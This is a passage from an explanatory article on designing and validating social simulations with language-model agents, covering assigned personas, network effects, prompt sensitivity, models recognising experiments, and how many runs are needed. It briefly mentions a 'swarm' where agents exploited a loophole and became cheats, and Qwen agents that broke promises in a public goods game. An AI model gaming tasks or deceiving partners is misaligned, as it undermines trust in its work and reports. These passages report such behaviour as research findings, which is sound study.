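The agents varied almost as much as people only when they kept the same neighbours and some agents had many more neighbours than others. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours every round, the agents became more alike but the people did not. The agents' variety came largely from their positions in the network, whereas people seem to bring much of theirs with them. The researchers also tried adding agents that moved at random, to imitate human variety.

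An agent's surroundings can have a lasting effect on it because its memory influences its next decision. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* reports that an agent's accumulated memory, as well as its persona, can affect its behavior. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the agents had no programmed roles but soon split into one group that entered the bar and another that gathered outside, where some stayed until the end.

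*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) assigned agents no roles, then coded their messages for behaviours such as leading, agreeing and making small talk. These appeared in 64.3 per cent of messages in groups but only 4.2 per cent when agents worked alone. Part of that gap is inevitable, since an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with. Groups of different models also developed more distinct behaviour than groups of copies of the same model, which is better evidence than the gap.

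Copies of one model can become a mixed population if they see different things and their early choices affect what they see next. In the swarm, for example, an agent learned of the exploit if it opened the library at the right moment, but not if it kept working on a hard proof.

*Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) traced this process in simulated traffic with language-model drivers. Small random differences between responses started the divergence, and each driver's reactions to surrounding traffic amplified it. Drivers came to differ in every run, but a driver that leaned one way in one run could lean the other way in the next. If the swarm works similarly, another run would again produce cheats and whistleblowers, but prover-theta might be a whistleblower.

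## How to tell whether the mixture caused the result

Copies of one model may behave alike even when an experimenter tells them to differ, just as they can come to behave differently without being told to. Suppose a simulation tells a quarter of its agents to be selfish, and the group's shared fish stock collapses. Those agents may have caused the collapse, or they may not have acted selfishly at all. A group of identical agents with the same average catch might have depleted the stock just as fast. The model may also have recognised a famous experiment and reproduced its textbook result.

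### Agents that don't fit their labels

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested whether a language model can act out a social role. They used three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but the design is still useful. They wrote three descriptions for each of four roles, such as "a shrewd businessperson" for a selfish agent, and gave a control group a neutral description or none. Each agent played a six-round prisoner's dilemma against four scripted partners: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, and two tit-for-tat players, one of which opened with a defection. In a separate dictator game, the agent decided how much money to give away.

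| Role | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Donation in the dictator game, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The roles ranked in roughly the expected order, but they did not reliably predict what an agent would do in a particular game. Selfish agents gave away almost nothing in the dictator game, yet they cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of that could be sensible self-interest, since cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner can raise an agent's own total score. Phelps and Russell had conjectured that selfish agents would cooperate at first and then exploit their partner's trust. But they measured only how often an agent cooperated, so an agent that cooperated for three rounds and then defected for three would score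 the same 50 per cent as one that defected first and cooperated later.

The altruistic agents were supposed to be unconditional cooperators. In the two older versions of the model, they cooperated less with partners that defected, as reciprocators do. In the November 2023 version, they cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time whatever the partner did. The same prompt therefore produced a different type of agent after a model update.

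Some games are also missing because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. According to the study's numbers, this removed about 14 per cent of the competitive agents' games and 4 per cent of the cooperative agents'. If the most ruthless descriptions caused most of the refusals, the remaining games make competitive agents look milder than they were. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) instead asks up to twice more after an unreadable answer and records a defection if the answer is still unreadable, which can only lower the measured cooperation rate.

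Newer models can also be sensitive to the format of a prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 to be strategic and maximise its payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They gave the same instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and the change in format alone shifted the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points. With 30 runs per condition, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. The same change shifted another model's cooperation rate by only one point, so a check on one model is weak evidence about another.

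Researchers can check whether the mixture caused the result by measuring how each type behaves before mixing the types. *NetworkGames* (2025) first tests whether its agents express their 16 assigned personalities, then has every pair of personalities play ten 20-round games before placing the agents on a network. In the payoff-scaling experiment, each player is told that it is either cooperative or selfish. Testing all four pairings separates the effect of an agent's own label from that of its partner's.

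The check also has to measure the behaviour that the label describes. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Grok and Qwen agents both kept most of their tokens when playing without messages, so counting contributions would classify them as the same type. But Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3 per cent of them, while Grok's deception rate was 0.9 per cent.

### A different average or a different mix

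Replacing one of four fishers who each take 10 tons with one who takes 25 raises the average catch to 13.75 tons and also makes a uniform group varied. Comparing the two groups can't show which change affected the result. The mixed village of rule-based fishers had the same problem.

One agent-based simulation of the public goods game separated the two statistically. It had nine types of agent, including free riders, agents that always gave all 20 of their tokens, and conditional cooperators, who gave what they expected others to give. The simulation covered all 495 possible groups of four, with 100 runs of ten rounds for each. The researchers then fitted a formula in which every member adds a fixed amount to the group's average contribution, depending on its type. A further term measures heterogeneity as

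1 − Σsᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the share of type i in the group. This is 0 in a uniform group and 0.5 in one split evenly between two types. Because the formula already counts the members of each type, the last term should capture the effect of variety itself.

When the researchers included only the three most common human types (free riders, conditional cooperators, and people who give more as others give more, but only up to a point), heterogeneity reduced contributions in almost every version. Where the effect was strongest, an evenly split group gave about 2 tokens less per member than the formula would otherwise predict. With all nine types, the estimated effect was usually negative but statistically clear only for a narrow range of assumptions about how strongly expectations influence contributions.

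The heterogeneity term measures how strongly the other members react to the one who differs, and the direction of that reaction depends on how that member behaves. These results therefore don't mean that variety is harmful in itself. In the earlier example of a free rider among three conditional cooperators, the group averages 2.2 tokens over ten rounds. If each member gave what its type gives in a uniform group, the average would be 7.5, since four conditional cooperators average 10 and four free riders average nothing. The heterogeneity term accounts for the difference. If an agent that always gives 20 replaces the free rider, the group is just as heterogeneous, but the others' contributions rise instead of falling, and the average is 17.8 rather than 12.5.

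An experimenter can avoid relying on such a formula by adding a control group with the same average catch but no variety, here four fishers who each start at 13.75 tons. If nobody ever changed their catch, the control group's lake and the lake with the greedy fisher would both be empty in the fourth month. Any difference between them in the actual runs must come from how the agents respond to unequal catches.

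### Agents that recognise the experiment

Two of the six principles in *The PIMMUR Principles* apply directly to assigned types. "Unawareness" requires that agents not know the hypothesis, the design or what the researchers measure. "Minimal-Control" requires that the instructions describe only the situation and the available actions, without steering the agents towards a result.

In the paper's test of unawareness, six recent models were given the instructions from published simulations and asked what each experiment was about. They answered correctly in 65 per cent of cases overall, 77 per cent for studies of cooperation and trust, and 91 per cent for public goods and common-pool games. In an earlier pilot, older models were right in 51 per cent of cases overall. The paper concludes that the problem grows as models become more capable, but the pilot covered only 39 papers and the later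 audit 350, so differences between the studies sampled may explain part of the rise.

Recognising an experiment doesn't necessarily change an agent's behaviour. The best evidence that it can comes from a simulation of friendship and enmity among three agents. In the original version, the agents saw a list of who liked whom, and 60.7 per cent of the groups ended in a pattern predicted by a well-known psychological theory. Some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 per cent. But hiding the list also made the task harder, and an agent that misjudges who likes whom will miss the predicted pattern even if it knows the theory. None of the paper's five reproductions involved a cooperation game.

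One simulation of fake news provides more direct evidence on steering. Its agents were instructed to show confirmation bias, and deleting that instruction reduced the share that believed the false story from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent.

Assigning a type does not always break the second principle. *The PIMMUR Principles* gives the example that making most agents highly selfish would be a violation in a general study of public goods games, but not in a study of how selfish individuals behave in them. By this standard, a study of greed can include a greedy fisher. Ordering the fisher to deplete the lake as fast as possible goes too far, because depletion is the result the experiment is supposed to measure. A goal such as maximising profit still lets the agent decide how much to take.

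The six models classified 50.6 per cent of instructions as steering the agents too much, but this figure is rough. GPT-5.6-Terra passed only 28 per cent of the instructions, while Gemini-3.7-Flash passed 73 per cent, and the models often flagged personality descriptions that human experts considered necessary.

To make the game harder for the model to recognize, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two moves "green" and "brown" instead of "cooperate" and "defect". The model may still recognize the game from its payoffs, so a useful check is to show the finished prompt to fresh copies of the model and ask what it tests. A good way to test a doubtful instruction, used in the fake-news reproduction, is to run the simulation with the instruction, without it, and with its opposite.

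### The right total from the wrong individuals

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared their agents with people in a human experiment. They tried nine models and used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to people's average cooperation. Its cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. On the regular network, the agents cooperated 29.1 per cent of the time and people 36.8 per cent. Since the researchers had chosen the model for its fit on this network, the match is weak evidence that it behaves like a person. The measurements of individual variety also showed that the agents were much more alike than people.

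Some participants in the human experiment seemed to play without a stable strategy, so the researchers replaced some of the Llama agents with agents that chose at random in every round. They tried several proportions of random agents and settled on 20 per cent as an illustration.

This improved the timing of ups and downs on the fixed networks. On the regular network, the correlation between simulated and human round-to-round changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47. On networks where neighbours changed every round, the overall correlation with the human trajectory fell.

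To compare individuals, the researchers calculated how far the agents' cooperation rates would have to shift, on average, to match the distribution among people. Random agents reduced this distance from 13.6 to 9.5 percentage points on the regular network with changing neighbours, but raised it slightly, from 9.1 to 9.5, on the fixed network where some agents had many more neighbours than others. On that network, the distance was only 7.4 for a model in which everybody cooperates at random at the average human rate.

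Much of the improvement would occur even if adding random agents didn't change how the others behave. Random agents cooperate half the time, so replacing a fifth of the agents on the fixed regular network with them would raise average cooperation from 29 to 33 per cent, closer to the human figure. The standard deviation would rise from 6.9 to a little over 10 points, still well below the 17.0 found among people. The agents would form two clusters, one near 29 per cent and one near 50, rather than covering the wide range of human behaviour.

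Adding random agents also did not correct how agents responded to their neighbours. On the fixed regular network, the probability that Llama agents would cooperate again after cooperating typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Adding random agents reduced this difference to about 26 points, perhaps partly because they ignore their neighbours and so dilute the other agents' exaggerated responses. After defecting, the agents responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people, with or without the random agents.

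Part of the harm an exploiter does to a group comes from how the other members respond, so a simulation of a mixed population has to get those responses right. A simulation can match the average behaviour of an ordinary group and still predict the wrong effect when an exploiter joins.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) shows that an overall cooperation rate can mislead. A simple learning rule cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, within the 20 to 50 per cent the paper takes as the human range. None of the paper's eleven language models fell within that range. But when the same rule chose how much of an endowment to contribute, its contributions fell by only 3 percentage points. Contributions from a rule based on Fischbacher and colleagues' conditional cooperators fell from 48 to 7 per cent,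 much as people's do.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, require their agents to reproduce a known human result before using them for anything new. In their first experiment, an onlooker could pay to punish a selfish player. Without personas, every GPT-4o agent paid to punish. Cross and colleagues added personas and other components until the agents showed the same effects as people, then kept the design fixed while they changed the experiment. An effect only has to be statistically significant and in the right direction, which is a modest standard. A stricter test would compare the agents with human data that was not used to choose their design.

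### How many runs are enough

Suppose a group with one exploiter survives in all ten runs. It would be natural to conclude that the group is safe. But if the true chance of collapse were 26 per cent, ten runs without a collapse would still happen about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. At 95 per cent confidence, the result therefore rules out only collapse rates above 26 per cent. In general, the upper limit after n runs without a collapse is

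1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives 45 per cent after five runs, a common number in the studies of language-model agents, and 9.5 per cent after 30. It takes 59 runs to get below 5 per cent.

The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of agents or rounds, because the agents in a run influence one another. Ye and colleagues therefore treat each run as a single observation.

Comparing two groups takes even more runs. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer, the resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 without the newcomer. If the newcomer had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about 46 per cent of the time. The table gives the number of runs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

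| Collapse rate without the exploiter | Collapse rate with the exploiter | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |

### A test of one exploiter

A sound test could use GovSim's lake and compare four groups.

| Group | Catch in the first month | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Four cooperators at 10 tons each | 40 tons | Baseline |
| Three cooperators and an exploiter that takes 25 | 55 tons | Total effect of the exploiter |
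| Four cooperators that start at 13.75 each | 55 tons | Same average without the variety |
| Three cooperators and a silent program that always takes 25 | 55 tons | Same catch without the exploiter's messages or changes of plan |

Here the exploiter replaces a cooperator. If it joined as a fifth member instead, the lake would have to hold 125 tons of fish to keep the amount per agent the same.

One exploiter in four is a large proportion, so a second experiment should look for the number of exploiters at which the lake collapses. Twelve agents could share the same lake and plan a joint catch of 40 tons, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 exploiters that each take 2.5 times their share. If nobody reacts, the lake can support at most two exploiters. If it collapses with only one, the cooperators made things worse, for example by retaliating. They must have cut back if it survives with three. The group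 with three exploiters also has the same proportion of exploiters as the group of four with one, so comparing the two shows whether the proportion is enough to predict the outcome.

Before the main experiment, the experimenter should decide what counts as exploiting, then test each type with scripted partners in the fishery, using several wordings and formats. An exploiter might, for instance, have to exceed its fair share in nine months out of ten. If an exploiter behaves well in the main experiment, the analysis should still count it as an exploiter, because dropping it would leave only the runs where exploiters behaved as assigned. A second analysis can group the agents by what they actually did.

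The main outcomes should be whether the lake survives and how much the cooperators catch, because the group's total catch would include the exploiter's gains. The first experiment needs 248 runs, 62 for each of the four groups. It would be better to split each group's runs across six wordings of the prompt, with ten or eleven runs per wording, because a result from a single wording might not hold for others. If the results differ between wordings, adding wordings will help more than adding runs of the same ones.
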